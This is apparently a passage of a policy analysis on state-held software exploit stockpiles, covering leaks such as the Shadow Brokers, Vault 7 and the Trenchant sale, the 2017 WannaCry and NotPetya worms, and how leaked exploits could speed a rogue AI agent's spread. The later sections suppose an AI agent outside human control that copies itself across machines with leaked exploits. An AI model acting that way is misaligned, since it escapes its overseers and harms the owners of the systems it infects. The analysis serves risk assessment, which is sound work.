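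The formulas assume, not quite accurately, that the risk is the same every year and that each flaw's fate is independent of the others'. In the RAND data, about 21% of exploits died in their first year and roughly 11% a year over the next four, so a flaw that has lasted a year looks somewhat safer than a new one. Flaws also tend to die together. Researchers told Ablon and Bogart that once someone publishes a flaw in one part of a program, many others start examining the same code. Suppose the 50 flaws formed ten clusters of five, and anyone who found one flaw in a cluster found them all. With a 5.7% yearly risk for each cluster, the chance of losing at least one flaw in a year would fall from 95% to 44%, but each loss would take five flaws at once.

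Only some of the stock would be much use to a worm. Of the 207 exploits in the RAND collection, 71 were remote. If a state's 50 flaws had the same mix, about 17 would be remote, and fewer still, perhaps a handful or none, would count as elite exploits. A stockpile probably holds few dangerous exploits, but they can stay secret for years, and EternalBlue shows that one is enough to do great damage. The evidence from before 2017 therefore supports the first premise reasonably well.

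### What AI has changed

Both studies describe a period when people did most of the searching. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026), published in September, found that AI is measurably changing how fast flaws are found, how fast attackers exploit them and which types are found. Kovacs (2026), in *Google: AI Is Changing the Pace and Profile of Vulnerability Discovery*, reported that flaws found with AI are more likely to let an attacker run code remotely. Remote code execution is part of what makes an exploit elite, so the most dangerous exploits in a stockpile may now be expiring fastest.

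AI could find many software flaws without finding most of the ones governments keep secret. If a product contains 1,000 flaws and AI finds 100 of them at random, any given secret flaw has only a one in ten chance of being among them. Nobody outside government can measure the actual overlap, because that would require a list of the secret flaws.

The overlap may have grown. Rates before 2017 were low partly because automated tools found shallow flaws and left the deeper ones to human experts. The Cipher Brief's *Anthropic Mythos*, a 2026 opinion article, describes Claude Mythos finding much subtler flaws, including race conditions (errors that depend on the timing of two operations). Race conditions were also the most common kind of logic flaw in the RAND collection, with 20 examples. The article also asserts that some of Mythos's finds were exploits that states had built over decades, but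 it names none, so this is a guess, though not an absurd one.

The cryptographer Matthew Green has argued that AI could shrink the supply of exploits that governments depend on, because software companies could use it to search their own code continuously and patch flaws before anyone builds exploits for them (summarised in Ofonagoro, 2026, *AI Could Shrink the Supply of Exploits Governments Rely On*). Police and intelligence agencies that buy hacking tools to get around encryption would then be competing with software companies that use AI to find the same flaws.

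But agencies can use AI too. According to the Cipher Brief article, every intelligence service will rush to replace its old sources as it loses them. Exploits were not very expensive to replace even before AI. Ablon and Bogart estimated that one took about a month of searching and then a median of 22 days of development, or roughly \$30,000 in labour, excluding equipment and failed searches. Models that can search code and write exploits should lower that cost.

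A stockpile settles at roughly the number of flaws added each year divided by the share lost each year, so whether AI enlarges or shrinks it depends on which of the two grows by the larger factor. An agency that adds seven flaws a year and loses 13.5% of its stockpile annually will end up with about 52. If AI raises the annual loss to 50% and the agency still adds seven, the stockpile shrinks to 14. To get back to 50, the agency would have to add 25 a year, which AI might well make possible.

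The slow stock of 50 would be more useful to a thief than the fast one. About half of its exploits would still be unknown to the software's makers nearly five years after the theft, whereas half of those in the fast stock would be known within a year. The thief could still use the known exploits on unpatched machines, and according to the Cipher Brief article, water utilities, regional hospitals and school districts are likely to stay unpatched for years. So AI probably weakens the "for long enough" part of the premise more than the "enough exploits" part, mainly for well-maintained systems.

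### Using exploits before they expire

Faster expiry might also tempt agencies to use their exploits sooner. A 2026 forum post, *Will intelligence agencies and hackers be incentivized to burn their stockpiled 0-days*, raised this possibility after Anthropic announced that it would give Mythos to partner organisations to find and patch flaws. Holders who expect their exploits to stop working soon have a reason to use them now, which could cause a burst of attacks just before the patches arrive. This is speculation. The author admits having no substantial background in cybersecurity and offers no evidence that any agency has behaved this way.

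The post also gives reasons for doubt. AI may not be finding the same flaws that the agencies' best researchers find. An agency that expects to have its own powerful tools may not mind losing a few old exploits. And the right target may be worth so much more than an ordinary one that waiting for it still makes sense.

A rough calculation supports that last objection. Suppose an exploit would be worth three times as much against a target that will become available in a year as against any target within reach today. Waiting is then worth about 2.6 times as much as using the exploit now if the risk of rediscovery is 13.5%, and 1.5 times as much if the risk is 50%. The agency should use the exploit immediately only if the risk is above two thirds. Agencies with no special target in mind have much less reason to wait, as do criminal groups that can make money from almost any victim. If there is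 a rush to use exploits, criminals may therefore begin it before states do.

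## How exploits and target lists have got out

The second premise of the accelerant claim is that exploits and target lists get out. In the known cases, hackers published NSA tools, a programmer leaked CIA files, an executive sold a contractor's exploits to a Russian broker, and Chinese groups apparently copied American tools after seeing them in use.

### The Shadow Brokers

On 13 August 2016 the Shadow Brokers posted two sets of files. One was free and contained tools for breaking into firewalls. The other was encrypted, and the group promised the password to the highest bidder. Hardly anyone bid. Some observers doubted the files were real, but within a week The Intercept had matched part of the code to an NSA manual from Edward Snowden's documents, and the network company Cisco had confirmed that one tool exploited a flaw the company had not known about. The files dated from 2013, so that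 flaw had probably stayed secret for about three years.

On 31 October the group published a list of servers that the NSA had supposedly broken into. In January 2017 it offered Windows tools for sale, then posted about 60 Windows files and said goodbye. On 8 April it published the password to the encrypted files from August, in a post that was partly a protest against President Trump's missile strike on a Syrian airfield. Six days later it released EternalBlue, several other Windows exploits, the software for running them, and files about a banking service bureau in the Middle East.

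The slow release helped defenders. The NSA knew from August that somebody had at least some of its tools, and Microsoft released its patch a month before EternalBlue came out. If the leakers had published everything on the first day, Microsoft would have had no time to release a patch first. Even so, attackers used the leaked tools to infect more than 200,000 machines within two weeks of the April release.

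Nobody has publicly established how the Shadow Brokers got the files. Suspicion first fell on Harold Martin, a contractor who had worked with the NSA's hacking unit and had taken home about 50 terabytes of data. He pleaded guilty to retaining defence information and received a nine-year sentence in 2019. But prosecutors did not show that he had passed anything on, and the Shadow Brokers kept posting signed messages while he was in custody.

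Reuters reported in September 2016 that investigators were also considering whether an NSA operative had carelessly left the tools on a remote computer about three years earlier, where Russian hackers found them. According to Reuters, the agency learned of the mistake soon afterwards and watched for anyone else using the tools. It saw no one, so it did not warn the manufacturers. If that account is right, the NSA wrongly took the lack of visible attacks as a sign that its tools were safe.

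Many observers, Snowden among them, suspected Russia. The evidence is mostly the timing, since the first release came while the US government was considering how to respond to the hacking of the Democratic National Committee. David Aitel, a former NSA computer scientist, said in 2019 that perhaps only the Russians knew who was responsible, and that even their involvement was unproven.

### Vault 7

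On 7 March 2017 WikiLeaks published the first part of a collection of CIA files that it called Vault 7. That part had 7,818 web pages and 943 attachments, and WikiLeaks kept publishing more for months. The files dated from 2013 to 2016 and described tools for getting into phones, computers, web browsers and smart televisions. A CIA audit found that the release had compromised 91 of the more than 500 tools in use in 2016. In July 2022 a jury convicted Joshua Schulte, a former CIA software engineer, of the leak, and in February 2024 a judge sentenced him to 40 years in prison.

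WikiLeaks held back most of the Vault 7 source code and offered to give software makers the details of the flaws first, which is roughly the normal disclosure procedure. Even so, Cisco found a serious flaw in more than 300 models of its network switches by studying the published documents, and an outside researcher had working attack code within weeks. No known worm used Vault 7 material, and anyone who had only the documents had much more work to do than someone who downloaded EternalBlue.

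The CIA was slow to notice the theft. An internal report from October 2017, which Senator Wyden released in 2020, dated the theft to spring 2016 and concluded that the agency learned of it only when WikiLeaks announced it a year later. If a foreign state had taken the files and kept quiet, the report said, the CIA might still not have known. But officials told Reuters in March 2017 that they had been aware of a breach since late 2016, which was still about half a year after the theft.

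### Peter Williams and the Russian broker

Trenchant, a unit of the American defence contractor L3Harris, writes exploits and sells them only to the US government and selected allies. Those governments can therefore draw on its stock, even though a private company holds it. Peter Williams, who had earlier worked for Australia's signals intelligence agency, had been stealing Trenchant's tools for two and a half years when he became its general manager in October 2024.

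According to court documents described in Zero Day's *Former Trenchant Exec Sold Stolen Code to Russian Buyer* (2025), Williams approached the broker in April 2022 under a false name and signed a first contract for about \$240,000. A contract from December 2023 was worth \$2 million. In total the contracts promised him more than \$4 million, of which he received at least \$1.3 million.

Trenchant kept its sensitive code on a network with no internet connection. This protects against outside hackers, but Williams had legitimate access and carried the code out on a portable drive. In October 2024 the company learned that a foreign broker had some of its code. According to Zero Day, the FBI told the company. Trenchant opened an internal inquiry and had Williams oversee it. The inquiry found no outside intrusion, and the company fired one of his subordinates. Williams sold another tool for \$500,000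 in June 2025, days before he met FBI agents to discuss the theft.

Williams pleaded guilty on 29 October 2025. He was sentenced on 24 February 2026, as the Justice Department announced in *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*. The judge noted that Williams had acknowledged harming the US and Australian intelligence communities. The Justice Department puts the financial loss at \$35 million, but Zero Day reports that this was Williams's own estimate for only two of the eight tools. The court eventually ordered him to pay the two companies \$10 million, on top of the \$1.3 million he already owed under his plea agreement.

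Far less is public about where the code went. The broker, Operation Zero, advertises that it resells exploits to customers including the Russian government. The US Treasury, quoted in MeriTalk's *Treasury Sanctions Russian Exploit Broker Operation Zero*, said the company sold the stolen tools to "at least one unauthorized user". Williams told the FBI that a South Korean broker was using code he recognised as code he had written and sold to the Russians. Zero Day's *The Sad Decline of Trenchant Exec Who Had Everything* infers from this that the code probably passed through many hands, potentially including criminal groups. That is plausible, but no published evidence identifies a criminal buyer.

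There is no public list of victims either. In the Justice Department's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Pleads Guilty*, US Attorney Jeanine Pirro said the exploits were "likely used against numerous unsuspecting victims". At the sentencing four months later, she made a weaker claim, about what they "would have allowed" Russia to do. Williams's lawyer argued that the tools were unclassified commercial products, that the broker also had commercial customers, and that Williams had picked the tools he thought least likely to cause harm. CyberScoop describes the tools as "exploits or exploit components", so some may not have been enough for an attack by themselves.

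A sale of this kind puts exploits in fewer hands than publication does, but they are likely to work for longer. Publication alerts the software's maker, while a buyer has good reason to keep the maker from finding out. Operation Zero paid Williams only after checking that the code worked, and one of his contracts offered \$10,000 a month for follow-on support, whereas code dumped on a public website comes without maintenance.

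Exploits can also pass to new users after an authorised sale. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Coruna* (2026) followed a kit of 23 iPhone exploits through three groups of users in 2025. In February, a surveillance company's customer was using part of the kit against selected targets. In the summer, a suspected Russian espionage group used it on visitors to Ukrainian websites. By the end of the year, criminals operating from China were using the full kit on a large set of fake finance websites to steal cryptocurrency. Google could not tell how the kit moved between the groups, but suspects an active second-hand market.

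Coruna, a kit of iPhone exploits, may have started in a state stockpile. PC Gamer's *iOS exploit kit Coruna may have begun life as iPhone hacking tools* reports that security researchers suspect the US government once used the tools. Kaspersky (2026), a Russian security company, is confident that the same author wrote Coruna's exploits for the core of the phone's operating system and those used in Operation Triangulation, a spying campaign that had targeted Kaspersky itself. Russia blamed the NSA for that campaign, and the US government has neither confirmed nor denied it. Kaspersky's finding, even if correct, doesn't establish who the author was working for.

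The kit was also old by the time the criminals had it. It worked only on iPhone software released up to December 2023 and required victims to visit a website, so it would not count as elite. The criminals evidently still found enough out-of-date phones to make it worthwhile.

### Tools copied from attacks

A state can lose an exploit without anyone entering its networks, because each use gives the target a chance to record and copy it. Two security companies have found apparent examples. Both attribute the original tools to the Equation Group, the industry's name for a hacking team widely believed to be part of the NSA.

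Symantec's *Buckeye* (2019) describes attacks by Buckeye, a group that researchers have tied to China's Ministry of State Security. In March 2016, Buckeye attacked a target in Hong Kong with a variant of an Equation Group back door. This was five months before the Shadow Brokers first appeared and more than a year before they released EternalBlue. About an hour after the Hong Kong attack, Buckeye attacked a school or university in Belgium. Symantec later found the tools on networks in Luxembourg, Vietnam and the Philippines.

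Buckeye delivered the back door with its own exploit tool, which relied on two Windows flaws. Exploits in the April 2017 leak also used one of them. Microsoft did not know of the other until Symantec reported it in September 2018. Symantec thought Buckeye had most likely observed an attack and rebuilt the American tools from its traces. Symantec could not rule out theft from a poorly secured server or a leak by an insider, but found less evidence for either.

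Check Point's *The Story of Jian* (2021) has the stronger technical evidence. Researchers had assumed that APT31, a Chinese group, developed the exploit it used against a Windows flaw that Microsoft patched in March 2017. Check Point compared the code with the Shadow Brokers' files and concluded that it was a copy of an Equation Group exploit from 2013 or earlier. APT31 made the copy in 2014 and used it from at least 2015. The exploit was local, so it could not have spread a worm by itself. Lockheed Martin, an American defence company, reported the attack that led to the patch, which suggests that the Chinese group had turned the tool against an American target.

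Check Point could not say whether APT31 had captured the exploit on a Chinese network, on a third party's network that it was monitoring, or from the Equation Group's own servers. If APT31 captured the exploit while it was in use, better security for the stockpile would not have helped. Exploits are most exposed to copying when an agency uses them often, especially against other skilled intelligence services. These cases also cast doubt on the NOBUS judgement. A rival had the same exploit as the NSA for at least two years, and nothing published suggests that the agency knew.

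### How often exploits get out

Outsiders obtained American tools in at least five known cases between 2013 and 2025, if Trenchant's tools count as American and the two security companies are right.

| Case | When outsiders got the tools | When the public learned | Who is known to have had them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow Brokers | 2013 or later | August 2016 | Anyone, after publication |
| Vault 7 | Spring 2016 | March 2017 | WikiLeaks; anyone, for the published part |
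| Trenchant | April 2022 to June 2025 | October 2025 | A Russian broker, a South Korean broker and at least one customer |
| Buckeye | By March 2016 | May 2019 | One Chinese group |
| APT31 | By 2014 | February 2021 | One Chinese group |

Five cases in 13 years is a rate of about 0.38 a year. If losses happen independently at a constant yearly rate $\lambda$, the chance of at least one in a given year is

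$$1-e^{-\lambda},$$

which comes to about 32%. With so few cases the rate is very uncertain. A 95% confidence interval runs from one loss every eight years to nearly one a year.

Only the Shadow Brokers' release is known to have provided exploits for worms that spread around the world, WannaCry and NotPetya. One such event in 13 years implies a chance of about 7% a year, but the interval is so wide that it is almost useless, since the true rate could be anything from once in 500 years to once in a little over two years.

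Both calculations leave out thefts that never became public. Outsiders learned of all five cases because somebody published, used or resold the tools, and a careful intelligence service might do none of these openly. If only one theft in three becomes public, the real number is about 15, but nobody knows the true share. The delays in the table suggest that the count is especially incomplete for recent years, since a theft from 2024 could easily stay hidden until 2027 or later.

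Some borderline cases are missing too. Nghia Pho, an NSA developer, pleaded guilty in 2017 to keeping classified material at home, and press reports said that Russian hackers had copied some of it. Other countries' suppliers have also had leaks. In July 2015 hackers published the files of Hacking Team, an Italian company that sold spying tools to governments, and within days criminals were using one of its zero-days.

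The thefts missing from the record matter less to the accelerant claim than their number suggests, because a rogue agent would still find it hard to get an exploit that a spy service has stolen and hidden. But each theft creates another copy that the original owner cannot guard, and the South Korean broker's use of Williams's code shows how a copy can spread to others.

Across the five cases, the median delay before the public learned of the loss was about three years. If exploits become public at the 13.5% yearly rate implied by the RAND lifespans, about 65% of a stolen collection would still be secret after three years, unless the victim noticed the theft and disclosed the flaws.

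So the record supports premise 2 well if the premise means only that exploits get out. A moderately skilled agent would need a powerful, working exploit to be released publicly. There is far less evidence of that happening, and most of it comes from one month in 2017.

### Why target lists are different

The Shadow Brokers also published the best-known leaked target list. Their files of 31 October 2016 contained about 350 internet addresses and 300 domain names in 49 countries, with the most in China, Japan and South Korea. The NSA had supposedly broken into these servers, some of which belonged to universities, between 2000 and 2010. Analysts thought it had used many of them to attack other computers. The NSA has not confirmed the list.

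The banking files of 14 April 2017 were more detailed. They concerned EastNets, a Dubai company that connects banks in the region to SWIFT, the network that carries payment messages between banks. The files appeared to show that the NSA had entered EastNets' network in 2013, and they included records of the company's internal machines and accounts. EastNets denied that anyone had compromised its service for customers, and said the pictures circulating online showed an old internal server it had retired. Such material has also leaked from China. In February 2024 somebody posted more than 570 files from i-Soon, a Chinese hacking contractor, which listed targets in some 20 countries and territories.

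A patch removes the same flaw from every machine that receives it, but no single fix exists for a stolen list of targets. Suppose an intelligence service used a flaw in an office gateway to enter 300 companies, and in each one it copied passwords and left a back door. The maker then learns of the flaw, and every company installs the patch. A thief with the service's list could no longer get in through the flaw, but might still get in with the passwords or the back doors. Each company would first have to learn that it was on the list, then search its network, change its passwords and perhaps rebuild some machines.

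However, target lists go stale on their own as owners retire servers, change passwords and move to new addresses. If owners replace or rebuild a fifth of their machines each year, about 26% of the entries on a list would still be valid after six years and about 3% after 16, which were the ages of the newest and oldest entries on the October 2016 list when it came out. Information about organisations stays useful longer than information about machines, because a company that handles payments for many banks is an attractive target whichever servers it uses.

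Public scanning has lowered the value of target lists further. In 2013 researchers at the University of Michigan showed that a single computer could check nearly every ordinary internet address in under 45 minutes, and commercial search engines now publish the results of such scans. An attacker with an exploit for a product can therefore find machines running that product without stealing a list. Whitehouse (2026), in *CTO at NCSC Summary*, quotes an account by Britain's NCSC of recent attacks in which automated agents tried one internet-facing service after another. The agents exploited no new weaknesses and used common tools, but the attacks were fast, persistent and cheap.

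Scans show only what faces the internet, not how a company has arranged its internal network, which staff accounts control the important machines, or where a spy has left a way in. The EastNets files contained information of that kind, which would be far more useful to an attacker than 350 old addresses. A rogue agent trying to spread as widely as possible would gain little from a list of servers that it couldn't get from a scan. An agent or a criminal trying to do serious damage to one organisation would gain more from a leak. The most dangerous list would be a current one of working back doors, since each entry would give access without an exploit. No such list is known to have leaked.

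### Notifying victims

For a target list, the equivalent of disclosure is *victim notification*, which means telling the owners of the listed machines that somebody has broken into the machines or marked them for attack. This takes much more work than telling one maker about one flaw. The owners of the machines on the October 2016 list were spread over 49 countries, and many would have been hard to trace from an address several years old.

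Notifying targets works when someone is willing to do it. After finding the iPhone exploits on Ukrainian websites, Google Threat Intelligence Group alerted Ukraine's national computer emergency response team and worked with it to clean up all the compromised sites. Since 2021, Apple has warned users in more than 150 countries that spyware may have targeted them. Both companies were warning about other people's operations, whereas a state that notified everyone on its target list would be admitting that it had attacked them, and would lose any access it still had.

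A state could warn some of the owners on its target list without warning them all. It is unlikely to warn a hostile missile programme, but it may lose very little by warning a university whose server it used as a staging post ten years ago. It could pass the warning through a national response team without explaining how it knew. Warnings are most needed when a thief has stolen the list without publishing it, because the owners cannot check it themselves and the state that compiled it may be the only party able and willing to warn them. The VEP charter covers only vulnerabilities, so it gives American officials no procedure for deciding whom to warn.

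## What the attacks of 2017 show about leaked exploits

The third premise of the accelerant claim is that exploits are the limiting factor in self-propagating attacks. If so, a leak of very good exploits should lead to worms that nobody could build, or nobody would release, before the leak. The Shadow Brokers' release of April 2017 is the only large test so far, and WannaCry and NotPetya followed within eleven weeks. The details suggest that exploits were the scarcest of the things the attackers needed.

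### The NSA's years with EternalBlue

According to press reports that Halstead and Righetti cite, NSA analysts spent nearly a year finding the Windows flaw and writing EternalBlue. The agency had the exploit by 2012 and used it for espionage and counterterrorism. Emptywheel's May 2017 blog post *The EternalBlue Source Might Have Been Able to “Fish DOD with Dynamite”* quotes former employees who told the Washington Post that the intelligence haul was "unreal" and that using the exploit was "like fishing with dynamite".

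They also knew EternalBlue was dangerous to keep. In the early years it often crashed the target's computer, which could have alerted the victim. One former employee said that if a target had found the exploit and used it against the United States, the entire Defense Department would have been vulnerable. According to the Post, that exposure lasted until about 2014.

The Shadow Brokers said their Windows files came from a 2013 disk. As emptywheel points out, if that is true, someone may have had the exploit while the Defense Department was still vulnerable to it and Microsoft had no patch. No public evidence suggests that anyone took advantage of this.

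The NSA warned Microsoft in early 2017, and Microsoft postponed its February security updates before releasing the patch in March. The leak followed in April, WannaCry in May and NotPetya in June.

Work on both worms began before the leak. On 9 February, researchers found an early version of WannaCry that could not spread by itself. Sandworm, the Russian state hacking group behind NotPetya, had started work on it in December 2016 and may have had the NSA's exploits by February, two months before the public did.

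### What the worms did

WannaCry, a worm that encrypted files and demanded a ransom, infected about 230,000 machines in roughly seven hours. Then a security researcher, Marcus Hutchins, registered a web address that the worm checked before doing damage. Once the address was live, most new copies did no harm. Kryptos Logic, a security company, estimated that this prevented 14 to 16 million infections and reinfections. The US government blamed North Korea, whose hackers collected only about \$250,000 in ransom.

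NotPetya also displayed a ransom demand, but its victims could not get their data back even if they paid. It entered organisations through accounting software that most Ukrainian firms used. It infected perhaps 670,000 machines, by one anonymous expert's estimate, and three quarters of them were in Ukraine. A Ukrainian official said it disabled about a tenth of the country's computers, half of them beyond repair.

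Nobody found an off switch for NotPetya, but its reach was limited because it spread only within the networks of organisations that used the accounting software. Those included foreign companies with Ukrainian offices, and some Russian ones. Maersk, the Danish shipping company, nearly lost all its data, but one crucial backup server survived because a power cut in Ghana had taken it offline.

Estimates of the damage are rough. The usual figure for NotPetya, \$10 billion, comes from a former White House official who published no calculations. Halstead and Righetti found only one study with published calculations, a 2023 paper by Crosignani and colleagues. It added up \$1.8 billion in losses at eight companies and estimated another \$7.3 billion among those companies' customers. Leaving out Ukrainian firms and all governments lowers that total, while ignoring the business that rival firms gained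 raises it. A cruder calculation, based on a Ukrainian minister's claim about lost GDP, gives \$2.6 billion.

Halstead and Righetti estimate that WannaCry caused \$1 billion to \$4 billion in damage. They got the lower figure by scaling up losses at English hospitals, and the upper one by assuming that each infection cost as much as a NotPetya infection. Despite this uncertainty, they think the two worms may have been the most economically damaging cyberattacks ever.

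### A natural experiment

Halstead and Righetti argue that the 2017 leak was a natural experiment, in which something outside researchers' control changes one condition and leaves the rest mostly unchanged. The leak suddenly made elite exploits, which normally only a few organisations have, freely available to everyone.

For the periods before and after the 2017 attacks, Halstead and Righetti use a list of costly cyberattacks compiled by the researcher Tom Johansmeyer. The list includes 17 major worms, 15 of which appeared between 1999 and 2008. None appeared in the next eight years. The other two, WannaCry and NotPetya, appeared in 2017, and they count no others up to 2025.

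Both worms contained the leaked code, so it is very unlikely that they struck within 74 days of the leak by coincidence. If two worms had struck at random times between 2009 and 2025, the chance of both landing in those 74 days would be about 1 in 7,000. It is harder to know what North Korea and Russia would have released without the leaked code. The best evidence is the early version of WannaCry, which could not spread in February, before the leak, but was a worldwide worm by May. There is no similar comparison for NotPetya.

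Attacks qualify for the list on the basis of public damage claims, many of which have no known method behind them. The list originally included Stuxnet, the American and Israeli worm that damaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges and came to light in 2010. Halstead and Righetti removed it because they could not find the source of its \$2.9 billion damage figure. Stuxnet's makers used elite exploits without waiting for a leak. If Stuxnet goes back on the list, every major worm since 2009 still used elite exploits, but not all of them followed a leak.

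Only three of the 15 worms up to 2008 used elite exploits. ILOVEYOU, which spread by email in 2000, infected about 50 million computers, and one study estimates that it took two person-weeks to write. Email filters and automatic updates later made such worms much harder to spread. Attackers came to need elite exploits because defenders had closed the easier routes, and they would not need them if they found a new easy route.

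### How much harder the exploit was

If exploits were the bottleneck, EternalBlue should have taken far more work than the rest of the worm. The NSA's analysts needed nearly a year to develop the exploit. North Korean hackers worked on WannaCry for at least three months, and Halstead and Righetti assume three to five. Neither team's size is public, but if the two were equal, the exploit would have taken two to four times as much work, which is a real but not enormous gap.

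Prices suggest a bigger gap. Brokers pay \$1 million to \$7 million for an elite exploit, whereas a component that encrypts or wipes a victim's files sells for about \$1,000. The brokers' customers are mostly governments, which would presumably pay less if they could easily make such exploits themselves. But an exploit's price reflects how useful it is as well as how hard it is to make.

A third worm, EternalRocks, appeared in May 2017. It used seven of the leaked NSA tools, compared with WannaCry's two, but did no deliberate damage. Its author abandoned it within a few weeks, after press coverage. If a lack of exploits had been what kept groups from building worms, several groups would be expected to build them soon after the leak. EternalRocks fits that pattern, but it is weak evidence because the number and skill of the people behind it are unknown.

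### What else the attackers needed

After April 2017 anyone could download EternalBlue, yet only states used it to cause damage on a global scale. Respondents to Halstead and Righetti's survey estimated that there are 10,000 to 100,000 individual professional hackers and about a million hobbyists. Some of them would surely have released a destructive worm if they could have. None managed anything like WannaCry, which suggests that turning an exploit into a worm was a serious obstacle. However, they had limited time to try, because owners were installing the patch, and a hacker who needed a year would have been too late.

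Even a state had difficulty building an attack around a leaked exploit. WannaCry had many errors, including a payment system that could not match ransoms to the victims who paid them. Hutchins has suggested that the worm got out before its makers had finished it.

NotPetya, by most accounts a more professional piece of work, did not rely on the NSA's exploits alone. It also used passwords taken from infected machines, and so reached computers that had the patch. Halstead and Righetti do not estimate how much each method contributed, but the answer makes a large difference to the leak's counterfactual share. Suppose WannaCry did \$2 billion of damage, all of it because of the leak, and NotPetya did \$10 billion. If the leaked exploits accounted for half of NotPetya's damage, the leak's share of the total is

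$$\frac{12-5}{12} \approx 58\%.$$

If they accounted for only a tenth, the share is 25%.

Elite exploits do not usually lead to worms. In a preliminary analysis, Halstead and Righetti used an AI model to sort Google's list of zero-days that attackers had used, and counted about nine elite exploits between 2020 and 2025. None of the nine led to a major worm, although Chinese state hackers used one against tens of thousands of organisations in 2021. Those who hold such exploits mostly want to spy, and a worm would draw attention to the flaw.

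### Why two states used American tools

Halstead and Righetti offer two explanations for why North Korea and Russia used the leaked exploits. The two states may have been unable to make their own, or they may have been able to but did not want to waste them. A worm exposes the exploit it uses, so a state that released one using its own exploit would lose a valuable spying tool. The leaked exploits were free, and they were losing their value because Microsoft had released the patch.

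Halstead and Righetti are unsure which explanation is right. They think Russia could probably make elite exploits in 2017 but North Korea probably could not. Either explanation implies that elite exploits were scarce even for states.

How much a leak would help a rogue agent depends on which explanation is right. If the two states lacked the skill to write such exploits, the leak gave them a new ability, and a leak could do the same for an agent. If they were saving their own exploits for espionage, the leak mainly made them more willing to attack. An agent that could write elite exploits and had no spying operation to protect would not have that reason to hold back, so it would gain less from a leak.

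### The survey

Halstead and Righetti also asked people to forecast what would happen if elite exploits became much easier to make. Their respondents were cybersecurity experts and "superforecasters", people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments. The first wave had eight experts and 13 superforecasters, and the second had four experts and 13 superforecasters.

In the main scenario, *Elite Exploit Uplift*, a study finds that AI enables a quarter of moderately skilled individual hackers to develop elite exploits within three months of full-time work. Respondents were to assume that the AI model had no safeguards and anyone could download it. The table gives the median forecasts for 2026. The two baseline probabilities are calculated from the increases reported in the forecasting study.

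| Forecast for 2026 | Group | No further AI progress | Elite Exploit Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a worm attack causing at least \$10 billion of damage | Experts | about 12% | 41% |
| | Superforecasters | about 5% | 15% |
| Expected damage from all data-damaging worms | Experts | \$15 billion | \$67 billion |
| | Superforecasters | \$10 billion | \$33 billion |

The respondents' estimates of how much damage would increase are more believable than their estimates of its level. Averaged over the years since 2009, WannaCry and NotPetya together caused roughly \$1 billion in damage a year. The respondents' baseline figures are much higher, and Halstead and Righetti call them implausible. They recommend treating all the numbers as orders of magnitude.

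The survey also relied on experts who happened to be available, some of whom had commented on drafts of the study. All respondents received a 16-page summary of the authors' background research, so their agreement about the bottleneck is not fully independent of the authors' view. The median expert did not expect Elite Exploit Uplift until the early 2030s, a forecast that Halstead and Righetti now consider conservative because AI models improved so much in 2026.

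Their own risk model is more useful for the accelerant claim, because it can be adapted to a leak. It divides attackers into five classes, from hobbyists to the most capable states. For each class $i$, let $e_i$ be the chance that it can develop an elite exploit within a year, $s_i$ the chance that it can do the rest of the work on a worm, and $w_i$ the chance that at least one member would be willing to release it. The chance of at least one attack in a year is then

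$$1-\prod_i (1-e_i s_i w_i).$$

With Halstead and Righetti's central estimates, the chance is about 4%. A public leak gives everyone the exploit, so every $e_i$ becomes 1 and the chance rises to about 15%, between three and four times as high. This is similar to the survey's result for Elite Exploit Uplift.

This calculation probably overstates the effect of a leak. It assumes that the exploit works for a whole year, whereas patches would make it less useful every week. Most of the increase comes from individual hackers. In the model, a professional has an 8% chance of being able to build the rest of the worm, and a hobbyist has a 1% chance, but no individual is known to have caused a disaster with the leaked tools in 2017. On the other hand, the calculation holds willingness to attack fixed, and a leak may make states more willing.

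### What carries over to a rogue agent

The survey was about AI helping people, so its figures do not apply directly to an AI system acting by itself. Elite Exploit Uplift would let thousands of hackers keep producing new zero-days, whereas a leak provides a fixed set of exploits. A rogue agent would be one more attacker, even if it made many copies of itself.

The damage estimates from 2017 are also a poor guide to the harm a rogue AI agent would cause. WannaCry and NotPetya were costly because they made data unusable, but an agent that needs computers to run on has a reason to keep them working. Conficker, a worm from 2008, may be a closer comparison. It infected about ten million machines, but the Ukrainian criminals who made it never used it for a major attack because it had attracted too much attention. Cleaning up after an agent that had spread that far would still be expensive, and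 the agent might have destructive goals, but there is no good basis for assuming it would do as much damage as NotPetya.

The obstacle that seems to have stopped individual hackers in 2017 might not stop an agent. Halstead and Righetti observe that writing exploits and writing worms may both depend on general coding ability, so an AI system that is good at one is likely to be good at the other. An agent that programs well but cannot quite write an elite exploit itself could make better use of leaked exploits than the amateurs of 2017 did.

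An agent might also manage without elite exploits, as the laboratory worm did. Halstead and Righetti leave open whether even a very damaging worm needs them. Premise 3 is therefore only plausible for AI agents, and is most likely to hold where machines are well maintained and common weaknesses are rare.

### A patch was not enough

Microsoft released its patch almost two months before WannaCry and 105 days before NotPetya, yet the worms still caused billions of dollars of damage.

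Before the patch, about 400 million computers were vulnerable. Even if the owners of 90% of them had installed the patch by 12 May, 40 million would still have been vulnerable, more than 170 times as many as WannaCry infected. The patch therefore cannot be the main reason that WannaCry stopped at 230,000 machines. Hutchins's discovery of the off switch was probably more important.

The patch reduced the number of machines the worms could reach. Halstead and Righetti estimate that worst-case versions of the two 2017 worms could have caused about \$100 billion of damage. Simple extrapolation gives far higher estimates, even trillions of dollars, but they reject these figures because defenders would have disconnected machines and damage does not grow in proportion to infections.

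Microsoft blamed governments for stockpiling vulnerabilities and compared the leak to the theft of Tomahawk missiles from the US military. Critics replied that Microsoft had sold the flawed product, and faulted it for initially limiting the patch for some older versions of Windows to customers who paid for extended support. Microsoft released free patches for Windows XP and other unsupported versions on 13 May, the day after WannaCry struck.

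Earlier disclosure would probably have helped much more. A study of updates between 2008 and 2014 found that 90% of users had installed a patch after between 129 and 799 days, depending on the software. If the NSA had told Microsoft in 2012, even owners who were slow to update would have had years to install the patch, and newer computers would have come with the flaw already fixed. But the NSA would have given up the intelligence that its former employees called "unreal".

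The survey's respondents also disagreed about how much time defenders need. Halstead and Righetti asked about a policy of giving selected defenders a powerful AI model four months before everyone else. The median respondents thought this would reduce the risk of a \$10 billion worm attack, but several respondents doubted that four months would be enough.

Some owners take far longer than that. In late 2018, more than a year and a half after the patch, millions of systems were still vulnerable to EternalBlue.

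## AI agents outside human control and their routes to a stockpile

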